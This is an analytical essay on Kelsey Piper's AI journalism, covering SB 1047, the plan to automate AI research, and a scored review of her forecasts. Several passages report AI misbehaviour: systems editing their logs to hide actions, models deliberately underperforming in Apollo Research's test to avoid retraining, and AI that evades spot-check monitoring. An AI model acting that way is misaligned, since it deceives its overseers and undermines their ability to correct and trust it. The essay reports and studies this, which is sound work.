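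In 2019 Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, had told Piper that AGI should not be "just a Silicon Valley thing" and that OpenAI wanted broad input. She now wrote that the company's concern with outside oversight "couldn't have run all that deep". The contracts support that judgement, because a company can't easily invite scrutiny while forbidding its best-informed critics to speak, but they don't show what the critics would have said. When a group of whistleblowers came forward in June, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted their complaints in the New York Times that OpenAI put profit and growth first and had used hardball tactics to keep workers quiet. Those are serious charges about the company's priorities, but they aren't evidence that it had hidden a particular danger.

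On 29 May, a week after the second article, Vox's owner, Vox Media, announced a deal to license its journalism to OpenAI. Piper's critical articles had already appeared, but from then on Vox was covering a business partner.

### California's AI safety bill

That summer OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. In June a state assembly committee recommended strengthening the bill's protections for whistleblowers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) pointed out that the recommendation came shortly after Vox's report and the whistleblowers' letter, though the timing doesn't prove that either caused it. The bill would let employees tell the attorney general or the labour commissioner about a model capable of causing critical harm, and would bar employers from stopping them.

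Piper (2024) interviewed the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, for a newsletter in July. As she described it, companies would have to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train and be able to shut them down in an emergency. She asked him about the critics' objections, beginning with who would decide what counted as an "unreasonable" risk. Wiener answered that the bill required no licence and that only the attorney general could sue under it, whereas anyone harmed by a negligent developer could already sue under ordinary law. When she mentioned that some people compared the bill to making engine makers liable for car accidents, Wiener replied that engine makers are already liable if negligent design contributed to the crash.

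Piper also raised a concern of developers who build on models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and modify. They feared that Meta would stop releasing such models if it might be liable for what other people did with them. Wiener said he had amended the bill so that developers didn't need to be able to shut down a model that had left their possession, and liability would pass to anyone who changed a model enough.

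The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, supported the bill and recommended Piper's writing on it. Commenters on his post *In Support of SB 1047* still objected that the original developer would be responsible for versions that others had retrained for less than $10 million. They did not see how anyone could test in advance for everything a stranger might do with that much money. Aaronson replied that removing the rule would gut the bill, because anyone with a copy of a model can strip out its safeguards cheaply. Both points are true. A developer who can't test for every modification can keep the model private, and people who build on free models had good reason to fear that companies would do so.

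Piper did not say in the interview whether California should adopt the bill, although some of her questions were favourable to it. She called it "wildly popular everywhere except in Silicon Valley". The state senate had passed it 32 to 1, and 77 per cent of Californians supported it in one poll. She also told Wiener that, as a reporter, she struggled to convey the stakes of AI to people outside San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign before the veto.

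### Handing AI research to AI

By September 2026 Piper was explicitly calling for regulation. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026), published in The Argument on 8 September, is subtitled "I think we should regulate the people spending billions to build a machine god". Piper based her case largely on the companies' statements about themselves.

Piper wrote that current AI systems can carry out elaborate hacks, steal credentials and edit their own logs to hide what they have done, and that they sometimes do so without being asked. The companies nonetheless intend to let AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI had announced "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.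 Piper wrote that this was the plan for "next spring", which would be 2027, a year earlier than the OpenAI target she quoted.

Human oversight must then shrink, she argued, because people have only so much attention. She imagined research teams of hundreds of thousands of AI agents doing two years' work in two weeks. If a thousand researchers had to supervise 200,000 agents, each agent would get less than two and a half minutes of human attention per eight-hour day. The researchers would have to rely on summaries written by AI systems, so they would depend on systems they did not fully trust for evidence of whether those systems were trustworthy.

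Some of her evidence is less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the research AI now does. Writing code is also different from deciding which experiments to run or which model to release. Less attention per agent doesn't have to mean less control, either. Tax inspectors deter most cheating by auditing only some returns, because taxpayers can't tell which ones inspectors will pick. Spot checks would work less well on an AI that could recognise them and behave better during them.

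The companies say the results of automating AI research will be worth it. OpenAI believes it will produce models that "directly enhance human welfare", and Anthropic says openly that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Piper reported that both acknowledge the risks. Automation could also speed up the alignment research for which she had wanted more time in 2023, though researchers would need some way to check the findings. Her main complaint was that the public did not know about the plan, and she was convinced that people would try to stop it if they did. That is a guess about public opinion, but her case for regulation doesn't depend on it, because people who would bear the risk have a claim to be consulted even if they would end up agreeing.

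Four days later, Brian Merchant, who writes critically about the technology industry, rejected the fear behind much of this debate in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026). He was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who had resigned with a warning that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, and he told readers not to worry about that. He wrote that AI systems had hacked companies and helped to draw up kill lists because people had "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". He blamed the corporations that profit from surveillance and automation, and called much of the talk of extinction "doom marketing" that persuades investors a product must be powerful.

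Marketing may explain why some executives talk this way, but it's a poor explanation for an employee who gives up his job to say it. Merchant and Piper also disagree on a factual point, since she wrote that some of the worst behaviour happened without anyone asking for it. A company is responsible for a system it has built and released, whether or not it intended the result. But if the result was unintended, better intentions won't be enough to prevent the next one. The two writers are closer on policy. Merchant wants the public to stop what he calls a predatory form of AI, and someone who shares his doubts about extinction could still object to companies handing their research to systems they can't supervise.

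Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, was also suspicious of the alarm, arguing that it brings in funding and that a slowdown might benefit certain companies. Piper worried in 2023 about rules that favour some companies over others. Regulators also have to decide what to do about other countries. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed slowing the pace of AI progress. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that if only American companies slowed down, Chinese models would catch up and eventually overtake theirs, and the danger would come from those models instead. Amodei's answer combines export controls on chips with a deal that would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. The problem of the least cautious developer, which Piper described in her 2018 explainer, now arises between governments.

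Piper has since argued that the public should want more from AI than survival. In "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?", she imagined an economy a hundred or even a thousand times larger in which most people still had little to look forward to, and wrote that "we could do so much better". Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, called her a good journalist but found the essay annoying, and told such critics to "stop demanding the impossible". Nobody planned the industrial revolution, but governments have since shaped particular technologies, and many have banned human cloning and restricted nuclear power.

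## How Piper's public forecasts turned out

For several years at Vox, Piper published probabilities for events in the coming year, though she gave none of her own for AGI in the articles above. The Future Perfect staff published these forecasts early each January and graded them around the year's end. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Piper, Dylan Matthews and Sigal Samuel were the first official journalists he knew of to do something like this. He traced the interest in grading forecasts to the Iraq war, when commentators who had been certain about Saddam Hussein's weapons turned out to be wrong but kept their standing as authorities.

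The list for 2019 had 16 predictions and cited Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who found that the best forecasters tend to have practised a lot and to be open to being wrong. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, turned the 2020 list into questions that anyone could answer, and did the same with the 2021 list. For 2025, it offered a $2,500 prize pool to people who forecast alongside the Vox writers.

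The 2021 list, which Metaculus credits to all three writers jointly, included a forecast that an AI breakthrough would lead to "a game-changing advance in biology". In July 2021 DeepMind released its AlphaFold system's predicted structures for about 350,000 proteins, which biologists have relied on ever since. But DeepMind had announced the breakthrough in November 2020, before the forecast year began, and nobody had defined "game-changing", so one could defend either verdict. In *22 predictions we made in 2021, and the 13 we got right*, Matthews, Samuel and Piper (2021) attributed some of their successes to chance, including a correct call on the Georgia Senate runoff, and stressed how much depends on careful wording.

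### Piper's five forecasts for 2022

On 1 January 2022 the same three writers published *22 things we think will happen in 2022* (Matthews, Piper and Samuel, 2022). *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong* (Walsh, 2022) reported the results that December, with an introduction by their colleague Bryan Walsh. Each forecaster explained and signed their own entries, and Piper signed five.

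| Year | Piper's forecast | Probability | Outcome as marked | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US unemployment will fall below 4 per cent by November | 80% | Right | 0.04 |
| 2022 | The world will have given 12 billion Covid vaccine doses by November | 80% | Right | 0.04 |
| 2022 | At least one country will have under 10 per cent of people vaccinated with two doses by November | 70% | Right | 0.09 |
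| 2022 | The US government will not renew its ban on funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous | 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 2022 will be warmer than 2021 | 80% | Probably right | 0.04 |

The "probably" was included because the year had not quite finished. Final temperature records later confirmed the forecast by a margin of a few hundredths of a degree. None of the five concerns AI. The only AI forecast on the list was Samuel's, which gave an 85 per cent chance that AI would find a drug promising enough for clinical trials. That forecast came true.

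The team as a whole did less well. Walsh counted 12 forecasts as definitely correct, two as at least partly right and six as wrong, for a total of 20. But the marks beside the individual forecasts add up to 22, with 14 right, one partly right, one probably right and six wrong. Matthews made four of the six wrong forecasts and Samuel made the other two.

The last column of the table shows the squared error of each forecast, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Piper gave a 60 per cent chance that the government would leave the ban off, and it did, so that forecast scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. A 90 per cent forecast of something that didn't happen would score 0.81. The average over all the forecasts is the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who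 answers 50 per cent to everything always gets 0.25.

Squaring the error means that a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by exaggerating. If she believes an event has a 60 per cent chance and says so, her expected score is 0.24. If she claims 90 per cent to look decisive, it worsens to 0.33, because the added penalty when the event does not happen outweighs the gain when it does.

Piper's average score over the five is 0.074, which is very good, but it covers only one year and a handful of questions. If 2022 had been a few hundredths of a degree cooler, the same five probabilities would have averaged 0.194. The other two writers' 16 clearly marked forecasts average 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent throughout. One forecast raised that average substantially. Matthews gave a 95 per cent chance that the Democrats would lose both the House and the Senate, and they lost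 only the House. He still thought 95 per cent had been about right for the House, but he had given that figure for losing both, which can't be more likely than the less likely of the two losses.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The three writers gave 80 per cent to five events, and four of them happened. Leaving out the forecast that was only partly right, their probabilities for the year averaged 71 per cent, and 15 of the 21 events (71 per cent) happened. So the team was well calibrated on average but still had a mediocre Brier score of 0.22. A forecaster can get both results by staying close to 50 per cent on most questions and being badly wrong on a few confident ones.

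All five of Piper's forecasts came true, and the probabilities she gave them average 74 per cent. Five forecasts are too few to show whether she should have been more confident, or to distinguish her from someone whose forecasts come true only 60 per cent of the time. If her probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all five would happen about 22 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent forecaster would get all five right about 8 per cent of the time.

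### How hard the questions were

A forecaster's score also depends on how easy the questions are. Alexander's example was a forecaster who can reach any score she likes by giving 100 per cent to the sun coming up tomorrow, the next day and so on. Nobody at Vox was doing this, but some of Piper's questions turned out to be easy. The world reached 12 billion vaccine doses in June, five months before her deadline. Seven countries were still below 10 per cent fully vaccinated in December, when one would have been enough. On 7 January, less than a week after the list appeared, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that unemployment had already fallen to 3.9 per cent.

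Piper did not know that figure when she made the forecast. For economic indicators, she looks at data from the past several years to see how often a forecast like hers would come true by chance, then adjusts for present circumstances. Choosing which years to use is the hard part. American unemployment had rarely been below 4 per cent over the previous two decades, but it generally was in the years just before Covid. She used the pre-Covid years because the economy seemed to be returning to those conditions, and she was right.

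Piper's reasoning about the weather was a little too casual. She wrote that betting a year will be warmer than the last is "generally an easy win" unless the last one broke records. The planet warms by roughly 0.02 degrees a year, but one year often differs from the next by several times that, so the trend alone gives only slightly better than even odds. A stronger reason for her 80 per cent forecast was that 2021 had been fairly cool by recent standards.

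One way around the problem of easy questions is to compare forecasters on the same questions. Alexander did this with the columnist Matt Yglesias and Metaculus, using a set of forecasts for 2021. Yglesias gave a 70 per cent chance that Israel and Saudi Arabia would establish diplomatic relations, and Metaculus users gave 38 per cent. The two countries did not do so, which gives Yglesias a score of 0.49 on that question and Metaculus about 0.14. Alexander pointed out that even this comparison was unfair, because the Metaculus users had two more months to watch events and could see Yglesias's number before choosing theirs.

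Doing better than someone who answers 50 per cent to every question is also a low bar. Astral Codex Ten reported that this strategy would have placed in the 11th percentile in a contest for 2022 with 508 entrants. The contest used a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes more severely than Brier's, so its results cannot be compared with Piper's 0.074.

### Why this says little about AGI

All five of Piper's forecasts predicted that current trends or conditions would continue: unemployment would keep falling, vaccination would continue, the poorest countries would remain behind, the government would leave its policy unchanged, and the climate would keep warming. This is usually the sensible way to forecast a single year. AGI would be a break with the past, and there are no earlier cases from which to estimate how likely it is. The method Piper used for unemployment could only start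 from trends in computing power or test scores, and forecasters disagree about how those translate into a machine that can do most people's work.

The length of a forecast also matters, because a correct prediction about one year reveals very little about the decade. Piper correctly predicted that the government would not bring back the gain-of-function ban in 2022, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

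Forecasts on the same list are not necessarily separate tests, because one event can settle several of them. The 2020 questions included whether the number of people in poverty would fall and whether carbon emissions would rise. Covid, which almost nobody had allowed for in early January, settled both by pushing poverty up and emissions down. Questions about AI are at least as closely linked, since a surprise in what models can do would affect forecasts about jobs, security and regulation at once.

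Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to score. Suppose one person puts a 10 per cent chance on an AI catastrophe by 2035 and another puts 1 per cent. If no catastrophe happens by then, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, and both look like excellent forecasters, even though the tenfold difference would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to slow AI down. We could find out who was closer if we could observe hundreds of similar worlds, but we have only one, and nobody will be left to score the forecasts if the catastrophe is extinction.

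Alexander made the more practical complaint that lists like these have little to do with a columnist's work. He had started putting predictions at the bottom of his own posts so that readers could check the argument they had just read. Piper could have done the same with her columns on AI progress. A column saying that AI is not slowing down implies a prediction about what models will be able to do in a year, and putting a number on it at the end would have let readers grade it.

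### The predictions for 2026

On 29 December 2025, Piper published a set of AI forecasts in The Argument, titled *AI predictions for 2026* (Piper, 2025). Her main prediction was that the digital world would be transformed while readers' day-to-day lives stayed "basically the same".

Piper began with 2025, the year just ended, because she held that a good forecaster starts with the past. She wrote that the best widely available general-purpose image generator was Midjourney 6.1 at the start of the year and, she argued, Google's Nano Banana Pro by the end. Her example prompts included one for four children crowded around a laptop on a couch, some perched on the back of the couch, all in absurd postures. Another asked for a playground where the poles reach the ground, the openings lead somewhere and gravity acts properly on a child hanging upside down. Such prompts test whether a picture makes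 physical sense, which is harder than making it pretty. She chose them because she thought they showed the contrast, so they don't measure how much image generators improved overall. She also wrote that most people could not name one thing about AI that had changed during 2025. If that is true, it supports the second half of her forecast, because it means a technology can improve a great deal without most people noticing.

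The headline is the only part of the article that people can check without a paid subscription. It sets no threshold for "transformed" or "basically the same", so readers could argue about both. Still, the first half would have been wrong if AI had stalled in 2026, as people who thought the technology was mostly hype expected, and mass unemployment or a disaster within the year would have disproved the second.

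By early December neither had happened. The first half of the forecast looks right at least for software, where many programmers adopted coding agents and the leading companies began handing a growing share of their own AI development to AI. The second half holds for most people, who still commute, cook and take their children to school much as they did in 2025, though programmers may feel differently. Piper deserves some credit for making both predictions together, since people who expect fast progress often expect everyone to feel it at once.

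### The 2018 explainer eight years on

Piper's 2018 explainer also gave no odds, but it described what AI could and couldn't do at the time. For example, she wrote that nobody knew how to build an AI that could read a book and remember its ideas. This was a fair account of 2018, but it stopped being true within five years. GPT-3, in 2020, could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. In May 2023 Anthropic gave a version of Claude the whole of *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed so that the narrator worked in machine learning, and the model found the change in 22 seconds. Spotting an odd line takes less understanding than following the novel's ideas, but current models can also discuss those ideas and apply an argument from one book to a problem in another. Reading a book in a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, however, so it starts the next conversation without the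 book unless the system saves notes or is given the text again.

Piper's other example was finding a particular person's desk, up the stairs, in a building the system had never entered. She called this hard but not impossible, and progress on it has been slower than on reading. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in. That takes much of the same ability to make sense of an unfamiliar place, though the robots moved on wheels and could not have climbed the stairs.

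The explainer's sceptics had also pointed to mediocre self-driving cars. Two years later Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless ride service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, and by May 2025 it had given more than ten million paid rides in several cities. The sceptics were right about the cars of 2018, but those cars turned out to be poor evidence that the whole approach would not progress.

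The most important statement to check is Piper's warning that a system might mislead its overseers, for instance by pretending to be less capable than it was. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, gave several models an arithmetic test along with a document saying that if they scored above 50 per cent, the developers would train the skill out of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 did worse on purpose, which closely matches what Piper had described six years earlier. However, the researchers had planted the document, so the test showed that models could behave this way when given an obvious reason, but gave little evidence of how often they would do so without one.

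The log-editing that Piper reported in September 2026 is stronger evidence on that point, because some of it happened without anyone asking for it. But it doesn't confirm her 2018 explanation, which was that a system would mislead people because being switched off would keep it from its goal. A model may also hide what it did because training rewarded work that looked clean to the person or program checking it. Such a model could deceive its overseers even if it had no tendency to avoid being switched off.
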